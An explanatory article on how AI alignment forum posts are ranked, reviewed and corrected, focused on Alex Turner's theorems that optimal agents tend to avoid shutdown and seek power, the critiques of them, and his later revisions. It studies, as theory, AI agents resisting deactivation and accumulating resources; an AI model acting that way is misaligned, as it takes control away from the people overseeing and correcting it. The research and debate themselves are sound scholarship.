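# How Authors of Influential AI Alignment Posts Have Retracted or Revised Them, and Who Noticed

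## How posts are published, voted on and corrected on the alignment forums

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public websites where researchers publish and debate ideas about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Many of the field's standard ideas first appeared there as posts. Some authors later changed their minds in public. Alex Turner, for example, proved theorems about when an ideal agent tends to seek power, but came to think he had badly overstated what they imply about real AI.

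Here, a correction is any public statement by an author that one of their earlier posts was wrong, misleading or overstated. A retraction is a correction that withdraws the post's main claim or recommendation, and a reversal is a change to a position that conflicts with one the author previously argued for. How many people see any of these depends a good deal on how the forums rank, email and resurface posts and comments.

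Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, according to its FAQ. LessWrong's team has also run the Alignment Forum, a narrower venue for specialists, since 2018. In 2021 only some 50 to 100 members could post there without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, and the software copies everything they post to LessWrong. The EA Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject, is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. The EA Forum used LessWrong's code for years, but in June 2026 its team announced a move to a new codebase, so the two sites' features may now diverge.

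Forum posts are unusually influential in this field because the forums were meant to do much of the work of journals. The AI Alignment Forum's founders wanted it to be the field's archive and library. They argued that immediate publication, easy linking and ratings by many readers (which they likened to peer review) would serve a young field better than journals or conferences. *An Alignment Journal* later set out plans for a dedicated peer-reviewed journal. Relying on forums means that nobody has the job of issuing errata. The author of a post normally decides whether to correct it and how prominently, whereas a journal's editors can attach a retraction notice to a paper even if its author objects.

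### Karma and the front page

Karma is the sum of the weighted up and down votes on a post or comment. A normal vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, which LessWrong's *Vote strength* values at 3 points for a voter with 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same table. According to one commenter on the LessWrong page, a post starts with its author's strong upvote by default, so established writers begin a few points ahead.

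LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, which may not be what they agree with. Comments have a separate agree/disagree vote, which LessWrong introduced as an experiment in 2022, but the FAQ describes no such vote for posts. An upvote on a post that corrects an earlier one may therefore express agreement with the new view, or only respect for the writer for admitting a mistake. Vote totals from different years are also hard to compare. The EA Forum introduced weighted votes in late 2018, and a commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* believes that nobody ever re-weighted earlier votes.

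Karma and age together decide a post's place in the list of latest posts. LessWrong uses the formula of Hacker News, a technology news site, with karma as the measure of votes. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives that formula as:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Every post eventually falls in the ranking because the exponent on age is larger than the exponent on votes. For example, with Hacker News's constants and no penalties, a post with 100 karma scores about 1.57 at four hours old. At 22 hours, with the same karma, it scores 0.13 and ranks below a four-hour-old post with only 20 karma, which scores 0.42. The older post would need about 431 karma to draw level. After a week, its score on 100 karma is down to 0.004. LessWrong makes other adjustments, such as a default boost for posts on rationality, but a post there still gets most of its exposure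 within a few days. An edit made two years later changes neither the post's karma nor its age, which are the main inputs to the formula.

Recommendations can also bring old posts back to readers' attention. On 23 April 2024, Ruby (2024) announced LessWrong's first site-wide experiment with algorithmic recommendations in *Take the wheel, Shoggoth!*. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes the mixed list that the team later made the default. Half of that list comes from the formula and half from a recommendation engine, which must fill 50% of its share with posts more than a year old. This helps corrections to old posts reach new readers. It does much less for people who read the original version, because the team tries to filter out posts a user has already read and reports that it has mostly succeeded. Readers also vote much less on older posts,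 so a corrected post's karma may still largely reflect what people thought of the uncorrected text.

LessWrong has since tested a feed that mixes new posts and comments with older recommendations. *How do you read Less Wrong* criticizes the feed for showing recent comments out of order, among items from years ago.

Moderators curate about three posts a week, marking them with a star and emailing them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. LessWrong reports that more than half of the subscribers typically open the email. A curated correction therefore reaches thousands of inboxes without subscribers having to look for it. If the original post was curated, however, later edits don't change the copy that subscribers already received.

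### The annual review

Each winter, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts in an annual review. It covers posts from the calendar year before the one in which it opens, and all of them are at least a year old by the final vote. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, which covered everything published there before 2021, borrowed LessWrong's reason for the delay: after a year the excitement has worn off, but people still remember how an idea affected them.

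LessWrong (2025) opened the review of posts from 2024 on 1 December 2025. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, the text that launched it, the team member RobertM argued that most of the site's subjects do not allow quick, decisive experiments, so the community needs some other way to find out whether the posts that once thrilled it still make sense. The process has three phases:

1. In preliminary voting, users nominate posts by voting for them. A post with at least two positive votes goes forward.
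2. In a month of discussion, users write reviews, which are special comments that assess the post.
3. In the final vote, users rate the posts that have received at least one review.

Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9, the maximum, uses 45, so the budget is enough for eleven votes at full strength. The site multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so users with high karma have more influence here too. It publishes results for all voters and for those with at least 1,000 karma.

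Most posts never reach this stage. Users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024 and reviewed 196, and 363 people voted, according to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. The 2022 review was slightly more selective, with 168 of 5,330 posts reaching the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Famous posts are far more likely than average ones to be re-examined, so the review is a more promising place to correct them than those totals suggest.

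The review is mainly a search for the best posts, which affects how well it exposes bad ones. One commenter on RobertM's announcement proposed an "anti-review" for posts that were popular but turned out to be false or confused. Another replied that anyone can already find these by comparing a post's original karma with its result in the review. That works only for posts that enough people have reconsidered. A third commenter pointed out an awkward incentive. A post needs a review to reach the final vote, so a critic who writes the first one helps put the post on the ballot. An author who wrote the first review to disown the post would do the same. However, the site displays a critical review with 10 or more karma whenever it spotlights the post. RobertM wrote that attempts to spread corrections beyond the site "can be pretty hopeless".

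### Ways to correct a post

An author who has changed their mind about a post can edit it, comment beneath it or publish a new one. These options differ in whether readers can vote on the correction separately and in how earlier readers might find it.

| Form | Votes of its own | How an earlier reader might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Appended notice: a dated note on the original page, usually at the top | No | By returning to the page |
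| Rewrite in place | No | By returning, and noticing the difference |
| New title | No | By seeing the title in a list or search result |
| Comment under the post | Yes | Through a subscription to the post's comments, or the list of recent discussion |
| Self-review: the author's own assessment, written for the annual review | Yes | On the front page during the review, or beside the post when the site spotlights it |
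| Follow-up post: a new post that corrects the older one | Yes | On the front page, through a subscription to the author, or by email if moderators curate it |
| New paper | Not on the forum, unless someone posts it there | Outside the forum, or through a post about it |

Editing the original post is the least noticeable way to correct it. According to the EA Forum's user manual, the site saves a new version, and when the author presses "Publish Changes", the live page updates, along with any automatic cross-post on LessWrong. The manual says users can ask to be notified of new posts by a chosen author, new comments on a chosen post, new posts on a chosen topic and additions to a series, among other things, but it doesn't list edits. LessWrong's FAQ doesn't list edits among its notifications either, though this is weaker evidence because the passage is old and promises an upgrade within a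 week or two. Neither document mentions that votes reset after an edit, so an author can put a retraction at the top of a post that still displays several hundred points of approval for the original claim.

These edits still help anyone who follows an old link, from a syllabus or a paper's footnotes, because the link leads to the corrected page. A notice helps such a reader more than a silent rewrite, because it keeps the original wording and makes clear what the author no longer believes. A rewrite gives newcomers a cleaner text, but it can leave other people's replies and quotations referring to sentences that no longer exist. Neither kind of edit changes copies elsewhere, such as the podcast episodes that the Nonlinear Library makes from forum posts with text-to-speech software.

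A comment gets its own karma but starts at a disadvantage if it comes late. One user complained under LessWrong's FAQ that early comments collect votes while many people are reading, then stay at the top, where they collect more. The problem is worse on the site's oldest posts, which show the oldest comments first because early discussions had no threads and would otherwise be unreadable. A reader responding to LessWrong's front-page changes objected that this order hides the comments that bring a post up to date. A self-review is also a comment, but it arrives when people are looking at the post again, and the instructions for reviewers suggest that authors share what they have learned since writing it.

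A follow-up post is the only form of correction on the forum whose age in the ranking starts at zero. It can also earn karma and be curated on its own merits. Unlike a notice, though, it may be missed by someone who arrives at the old page. LessWrong lists a pingback, an automatic link to the newer post, below the old one, but readers have to scroll down to find it. To reach both these readers and those who follow new posts, an author has to write the new post and also add a notice to the old page.

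### What an author may take back

Corrections differ in content as well as form. The simplest fix a technical error, such as a false step in a proof, a bug in the code or a wrong number. Any competent reader can check both the error and the fix, and a short edit is often enough because the rest of the post may be unaffected.

An author may instead stand by a result but withdraw the claim that it bears on the question that made people care about it. Turner's second thoughts about his power-seeking theorems are mainly of this kind. Rechecking the proofs cannot settle the dispute, which is over whether real AI systems resemble the agents in the theorems. The author has no special authority on that point and may have been right the first time. Readers can easily misunderstand such a correction, concluding either that the mathematics was false or that, because the mathematics is sound, nothing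 important has changed.

Lastly, an author may retract advice on what to study, fund, build or worry about. Advice can become wrong even when every factual claim around it is still true, because circumstances changed or because the author now weighs the same facts differently. The gap between new and earlier readers also matters most for advice, because someone who followed it may have spent years on it and has little reason to return to the page, where new readers can see the retraction.

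## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they leave open

Turner's theorems address an older question, whether agents with very different goals tend to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that highly capable AI systems would. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the more general instrumental convergence thesis, that some means are useful for so many ends that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, one AI might want paperclips, another might want a webcam to show only blue pixels, and a third might want people to look happy. All three could do more towards their goals if they stayed switched on and had more computers, even though none of them values either for its own sake.

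The case that agents tend to seek power was mostly informal until Turner (2019) used small games to explain a formal theory in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), contains the proofs. They revised the paper several times before the 2021 version appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

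### Rewards, discounting and optimal policies

The theory describes the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a set of possible states with the actions available in each and a rule for which state comes next. The rule may involve chance, but it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In Pac-Man, the state is what is on the screen and the actions are the directions the player can move in.

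A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward for every step it spends there. Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ (gamma) is the discount rate. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away is worth half as much as one now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

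A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total reward. Researchers usually start with one reward function and look for its optimal policy. Turner instead kept the world the same, varied the reward function and looked for what the optimal policies had in common.

### POWER and the waiting game

The post's main example is a game in which the agent first chooses between eating candy and waiting. If it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug. Once it has chosen candy, chocolate or the hug, it stays in that state for good. Turner gave each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so some reward functions favour candy, some chocolate and some the hug.

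The more options an agent has, the better its best option is likely to be. If each option's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all n rewards fall below x is x^n, so the highest reward averages n/(n+1). That average is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

POWER, which Turner writes in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, applies this idea to states. It measures how well an agent can do from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

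POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which is subtracted because the agent can't control it. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step, because the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

An agent that has eaten the candy has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that has waited can still pick the better of two treats, so its POWER is 2/3. At the start, POWER depends on how patient the agent is. An impatient agent compares only the next two states, candy and waiting, and averages 2/3. A patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it picks the best of three end states and averages 3/4.

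Turner also asked how often each action is optimal. An action is "more probable under optimality" than another if it is optimal for a larger share of reward functions, weighted by likelihood. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer candy or waiting. A patient agent prefers waiting under 2/3 of reward functions, because waiting leads to two of the three end states and each is equally likely to be the best. Between these extremes, the share rises steadily with γ and equals 1/2 + γ/6. This is the average per-step reward from waiting, (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3, which is also the chance that waiting beats candy because candy's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

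| | Impatient agent (γ near 0) | Patient agent (γ near 1) |
|---|---|---|
| POWER after eating candy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| POWER after waiting | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| POWER at the start | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward functions for which waiting is optimal | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The same reasoning gives higher percentages in games with more possible endings. In one Tic-Tac-Toe position in the post, five moves end the game at once and a sixth leads to five other possible endings. If the rewards for endings are random, a patient agent has a 50% chance of preferring the sixth move and a 10% chance of preferring each of the others. If shutdown is one of a thousand possible endings, a patient agent avoids it for 99.9% of reward functions.

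### What symmetry proves

Independent random rewards describe real tasks poorly, as Turner acknowledged in the post. The 2021 version of the paper drops this assumption. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to candy, chocolate and the hug. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, so a patient agent waits in the other four.

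The proof generalises this. Suppose one action leads to a set of options, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first, meaning that swapping some states for others would turn the first set into part of the second. If a reward function favours the smaller set, making the same swap in its rewards produces one that favours the larger set. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least half of the reward shuffles that are not ties favour the larger set. If the larger set has an extra option that could be uniquely best, the smaller set can't always do as well.

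Turner and colleagues therefore state their main result in terms of symmetry. They prove that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions. The result has two forms. The first holds at every discount rate, but it requires the larger set of options to contain a step-by-step copy of each course of action in the smaller set, and few environments meet that condition. The second covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It applies much more widely because only the long-run destinations have to match.

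The theorems apply naturally to shutdown, which in many models is a single state with no way out, while staying on can lead to many other end states. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

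"Most" here means most shuffles of a given reward function, and the theorem may guarantee only a bare majority of them. It applies to any starting reward function, but its conclusion is about that function's shuffles as a group, so an individual reward function can be an exception. For example, if candy really is worth 10, a patient agent eats the candy.

An action can also lead to more POWER and yet be optimal less often. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent could settle in any of three places. Going north keeps all three within reach, while going northeast rules out one but avoids a detour on the way to the other two. With uniform random rewards and a patient agent, north leads to more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because the detour is worthwhile only if the place ruled out by going northeast is the best of the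 three. This is why the theorem for patient agents requires, roughly, that the two actions lead to separate sets of destinations. Shutdown meets that condition automatically, since an agent can't do anything else once it is off.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but there is no comparable theorem about this. They also wrote that they did not yet formally understand when, or even whether, POWER-seeking agents disempower other agents around them.

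### Retargetability

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so the obvious next step was to drop the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considered any procedure that takes in a parameter and makes some outcomes more likely than others. The parameter might be a reward function and the procedure might be an entire training process. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if there is a swap within the parameter that makes the procedure favour the second set whenever it favoured the first.

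The simplest example again uses Pac-Man, with three possible endings: a ghost, a cherry and an apple. If an agent assigns the highest utility to death by ghost, swapping that utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive. Each assignment of utilities that favours death therefore has two variants that favour survival. The general theorem is that if n such swaps are available and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many shuffles of the utilities favour the second set of endings (here, the cherry and the apple) as favour the first (the ghost). This settled the question, raised in the 2021 paper, of whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency.

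The result is broad enough to cover both an agent that learns by trial and error which of several actions gives the most reward and one that picks its ending at random. The random agent escapes the ghost two times out of three whatever the utilities are, so it counts as retargetable, if only trivially. "Tends to seek power" here describes where a procedure usually leads, and the procedure need not contain anything like a wish for power. An agent that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

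Turner and Tadepalli connected retargetability to capability through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure elsewhere does not change its behavior. A better algorithm might also explore three more rooms, one containing a sword. If the designers reward it for each item it holds at the end, and the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent can stay where it is. If they swap the two values, it leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expected more impressive training methods to be more retargetable in general, and concluded that sufficiently advanced ones would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

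However, the theorem's implications depend on what the designers can redirect. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. A procedure that is retargetable over first moves tends to choose one of the other four, and the player dies. One that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to go down the ladder, because far more outcomes lie beyond it. The same theorem implies both tendencies, so applying it to a real system requires knowing which aspects of the agent's behaviour the designers can change by altering its training.

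### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner's original post drew a strong conclusion about real AI. He argued that an agent's best plan seemed unlikely to lie in the relatively small part of the future in which it cooperates with humans, and added, "These results translate that hunch into mathematics."

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in an exchange of comments with Turner that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The optimal policy in a world like ours would be absurdly complex and take infinite computing power to find. A human with the optimal brain for reproducing would presumably be born knowing a vast amount, but we learn nothing from that about how actual people behave. Ngo also pointed out that we can say useful things about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, without knowing the optimal way to play StarCraft. An optimal policy lists the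 best action for every state, which makes it more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and Ngo thought studying it could make people worse at understanding real intelligence.

Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified case to understand before moving on to realistic ones. He noted that some training algorithms provably converge on optimal policies, but conceded that these proofs cover small problems where the algorithm can store a value for every state, not the neural networks that people use in practice. His better argument was that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that shutdown is bad for most goals. People can see this without computing an optimal policy, so a superintelligent system presumably could too.

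That is a reasonable answer on optimality, and the 2022 paper strengthened it. But it doesn't address Ngo's other objection, that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions used to train it. A randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function might get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. Or perhaps neural networks readily learn to follow rules but seldom learn to plan towards outcomes, so agents could do well on almost any reward function without learning to seek power. Turner agreed that this was important. He still thought the theorems were useful for ruling out some kinds of behaviour if the trained agent did pursue its reward, and he doubted that studying them would make anyone's reasoning worse. He later conceded much of Ngo's case.

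A reward function need not become the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward supplies the signal used to adjust the network during training, and so shapes how the network behaves in new situations. Reward does not ensure that the network will try to get reward once training is over. An agent rewarded for collecting coins might come to value coins, moving to the right, or nothing in particular, so we can't count goals by counting reward functions.

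Turner and Tadepalli tried to bridge the gap with what they acknowledged was speculation. They suggested that a highly capable agent may pursue goals that it represents internally, and that different rewards in training would probably give it different goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. This is plausible, but the theorem requires something stronger. Swapping rewards would have to consistently redirect the trained agent from outcomes that don't require power to outcomes that do. Whether real training works that way is an empirical question.

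### How the model divides up the world

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post for LessWrong's annual review. Wentworth called the post excellent and thought its notion of power was basically right, but considered the kind of MDP it used a bad model of the problem. Each state in such an MDP describes the whole world without dividing it into parts, which makes it hard to talk about resources, several agents competing for the same things, or an agent that cares about only some parts of the world.

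Wentworth thought a better theory would explain which features of an environment make some things worth having for almost any purpose. In a real-time strategy game, players can constantly build and destroy units and buildings, but over long periods mostly just a handful of resource counts matter. Any player who wants to influence the distant future has to compete for those resources. Wentworth suggested that many environments share this structure, where only a few nearby variables affect anything far away, and that one could describe it without mentioning agents.

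Turner began his reply to Wentworth with "You're right," then compared his results to the Sylow theorems in algebra, which let one draw conclusions about what is inside a group (a kind of mathematical structure) from its size. Likewise, anyone who knows certain summary facts about an MDP can conclude that power-seeking tends to be optimal in it, even without a constructive explanation of why. Wentworth called the analogy perfect. Both considered the theorems sound but incomplete, which fits the 2021 paper, where shutdown has a theorem but resources have only a conjecture.

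A commenter who posts as Ofer was much more critical. Under the original post, Ofer reported spending hours on the paper without understanding it and worried about using it to persuade outsiders. Turner replied that most readers had understood the important parts, though a few intelligent ones had not, and offered to send Ofer a draft of his planned rewrite. In 2021, after more than 40 hours of reading and discussion, Ofer argued that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core AI alignment argument. Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions in it but found no simple description of the environments its main claim covered and no explanation of why those environments mattered. Ofer also thought the paper dealt with only one convergent goal, self-preservation.

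Turner strongly disagreed with most of this. He accepted that the paper should not be cited in that way, but thought the warning was no longer needed because the paper had changed so much. It now contained plenty of caveats, including a statement that the results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Ofer pointed out that the title could still give readers the opposite impression.

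The two also argued over examples. Ofer described a car on a one-way street with several stops, the last of which has no exit. Staying put leads to more POWER because it keeps every later stop available, but at most of the stops, the majority of reward functions favour driving on. Turner answered that the theorem for patient agents doesn't cover this choice, since staying and driving on can lead to the same destinations. The theorem does correctly imply that most patient agents end up somewhere other than the last stop. He agreed that the paper needed to explain the theorem's condition better.

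Another of Ofer's examples is harder to dismiss. If a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, no policy can guarantee reaching a particular final state, because that state includes the ghost's position. The exact matching that the theorem requires then fails, although intuitively the player has just as much reason to stay alive. Turner and colleagues noted that irregular randomness could make the condition hard to satisfy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet them doesn't show that agents in such a world would accept shutdown. But the real world is full of irregular randomness, so the theorems may not apply to it.

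Even where the theorems apply, their conclusion isn't obviously alarming. One commenter on Turner's post observed that if agents tend to keep their options open, they also tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds like good news. The 2021 paper includes such an example, in which optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away. Turner replied with a world shaped like a branching tree, where agents prefer the branch with more endings but eventually choose one ending and use up all their options. The commenter granted that irreversible choices are unavoidable in a tree, but expected agents to tend to choose reversible options in worlds that have them. The same mathematics describes an agent that spares a vase and one that resists its operators. Calling the second agent dangerous requires further assumptions about what else is in the environment and what the agent does with its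 options.

### What counting reward functions cannot show

Turner's 2019 post anticipated the objection that nobody designs an AI by shuffling rewards at random, and answered it with an analogy. If you had good reason to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer blow up and kill you, you would stop typing your thesis until you understood what makes computers explode, even though a thesis is not a random string.

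The analogy works well if designers have little idea which goals are dangerous or which goals their training will produce, and less well the more they know. Turner and colleagues were more careful on this point in the 2021 paper. They acknowledged in a footnote that they had counted every shuffle equally even though some are more likely in practice. They also wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but cautioned that it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

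David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, pressed the objection further in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He first separated claims that people often conflate. Power may be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for almost anything, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack comparable restraint. Theorems about keeping options open do not show this, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others.

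Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the point about counting most clearly. Consider someone who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and helping ranks highest in only six. Nobody would conclude that this person is lucky not to be a criminal, or that adding more possible crimes to the list would make a crime more likely. People act on the values they have, so the other assignments matter only if the person could easily have ended up with them, and upbringing makes some values far more likely than others. Thorstad argues that AI training, which Turner's model leaves out, does the same.

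Thorstad's other main example targets the treatment of shutdown as a single state. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can wander among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go in. According to Thorstad, Turner could accept this, but then the danger would have an easy fix. Or he could say that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states would show little about what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

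The second half of this dilemma is more damaging. The Dreamland example shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into states, although Dreamland itself is not much of a safety measure, because an agent that cares about something in the outside world has no reason to enter it. Turner stated explicitly in his post that his conclusion assumed a single state for shutdown. In reality, the world can continue in countless ways after an AI is switched off, and the AI might care which one happens. Counting each of those as a separate state could give a very different answer. One can still argue that an agent controls the future better by staying on, but that argument depends on what the agent can influence and what it wants, and counting end states does not establish either.

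Thorstad's own case also has a gap. It relies on the idea that even moderately good training would give an AI enough moral understanding and motivation to reject the disempowerment of humanity. Language models reproduce many human moral judgements, as Thorstad notes, but an agent can understand a moral reason without being moved by it. Thorstad grants that someone could argue for this possibility and asks for the argument. That argument would need evidence about how training affects an agent's motives, which neither the theorems nor the objections to them provide. By the time Thorstad's first paper appeared, Turner had withdrawn much of what he once claimed for the theorems.

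## How Alex Turner withdrew his claims about power-seeking, 2019 to 2024

Turner corrected a mistake about one of his theorems in the month the paper appeared. He took much longer to doubt that the theorems matter for real AI, and his doubts grew over two papers and several forum posts. Some of his statements from those years are hard to reconcile.

### The misread theorem

Turner's post, now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, originally had "Provably Instrumentally Convergent" in its title and claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of later versions of the paper, pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted a result on which this claim partly rested. Turner quickly softened the post and explained the problem in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*,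 which was online by 26 December 2019.

The result in question, the paper's last theorem, divides the POWER of a state into contributions from the different courses of action that could be optimal from there. According to one commenter's summary, if one set of these courses of action contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. Each contribution already depends on how often that course of action is optimal, although the theorem appears to link power to behaviour.

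The waiting game shows the circularity. For a patient agent, waiting is optimal under 2/3 of reward functions and candy under 1/3, and the best treat is worth 3/4 on average. Waiting therefore contributes 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 to the agent's POWER at the start, and candy contributes 1/4. Since waiting contributes twice as much as candy, K is 1, and the theorem implies that waiting is at least as likely to be optimal. But calculating the two contributions already requires knowing that waiting is twice as likely to be optimal. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological".

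Shah suggested a counterexample to the broader claim. Suppose college leads to a choice of two careers and trade school leads to a third, but you can also go to college after trade school. Trade school gives you more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three, and trade school would then only be a detour. The paper's later example of an agent choosing between north and northeast has the same structure.

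Turner accepted that this ruled out any theorem that agents head for whichever future states have the most power, because some powerful states are too far out of the way. He kept the conclusions about Pac-Man and Tic-Tac-Toe for very patient agents, and he knew of no error in the proofs. He also thought there was a good chance of proving a weaker general claim, that an agent starting from a given state tends to move towards states that give it more control over the future. If that failed, he expected the main consequence to be slightly less aggressive claims when presenting the work to other AI researchers.

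The comments on the clarification also gave two reasons for imperfect agents to seek power. One commenter imagined a world of places joined by random paths, where a place is powerful if an agent can reach most others from it. Such a place usually stays well connected even if a few paths turn out to be blocked, so going there protects an agent against errors in its map. Turner told another commenter that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. The theorems left out both reasons because they dealt with optimal agents, which have perfect maps and unlimited foresight.

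### The rewrite for the annual review

On 23 December 2020, Turner published a rewritten version of the post for LessWrong's review of 2019 posts and described what he had changed. He acknowledged that the original had stated its conclusion too broadly. He also reported that the general claim he had hoped to prove was false, and gave a counterexample.

In the counterexample, an agent at a crossroads can go to a glade and stay there for good, or to an oasis. The oasis leads only to a rock, where the agent chooses between two final destinations. Going to the oasis gives the agent more power on any reasonable definition, because it still has a choice to make. Each place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the chance that a reward is below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. An agent in the glade gets one reward forever, while an agent that goes to the oasis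 gets a weighted average of several. With this distribution, the glade's reward is higher than that average slightly more than half the time if the agent is impatient enough.

Turner gave the glade about a 91% chance of being optimal at one discount rate, but this figure is too high. The glade's reward exceeds a value y with probability 1 − y². The other route is worth at least 2/3 on average, and variation around that average only lowers the glade's chance of being optimal, so that chance is at most 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. At γ = 0.2, it is about 51%. The counterexample still works because it needs only a chance above 50%.

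The new version replaced the general claim with conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal, and included a warning to apply them carefully. Whether a step is generally useful depends on what the agent can already do. For example, someone who needs to travel quickly to a random point on Earth should probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but the airport is not useful if they have a private jet that can take off from anywhere.

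Turner also changed the terminology. Andrew Critch, another co-author of the paper, had asked what was "converging" in instrumental convergence, since the theorems involve no process that approaches a limit. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental" and put the phrase in the post's title, but had dropped it by 2022. The current title uses "convergently" again and still has "Often" in place of the original "Provably".

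"One year later, I remain excited about this post," Turner wrote in his review, and he was still excited about its implications too. He had spent several hundred hours since the previous December extending the results and rewriting the paper, and he believed the theory helped explain part of what makes alignment difficult. The rewritten post still contains a sweeping claim about real AI, that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and has a shutdown state. Turner had made the mathematics more careful but had not yet questioned whether optimal policies were a good guide to the AI systems people would build.

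On 21 July 2021, Turner added a note to the post explaining that the theorems no longer needed rewards to be independent and identically distributed. This update broadened the result rather than correcting it. He also noted that the post described the sixth version of the paper, which was by then out of date.

In the paper that followed, Turner and colleagues wrote that agents maximising their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They acknowledged that their results covered only optimal policies in finite MDPs, but expected the key conclusions to generalise.

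### Doubts about reward, 2022 and early 2023

In his PhD thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (June 2022), Turner still strongly connected his results to real AI. He imagined an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* that gets a reward only in the starting state and so learns to stay there. If the designers moved the reward to the end of the game, only a training method that explored enough would find it. Turner took his results to suggest that sufficiently capable training methods would also tend to produce agents that seek power outside games. He thought training agents on real-world reward was not yet dangerous only because they could not learn such complicated sequences of actions.

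That argument assumes that any agent with enough skill would pursue its reward. Turner soon rejected this assumption in an essay arguing that trained networks need not have reward as their goal. The October 2022 version of the sequel paper takes the essay into account. In it, Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from better training methods to power-seeking agents as speculation, and write that such methods "may (eventually)" produce such agents. They also note that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

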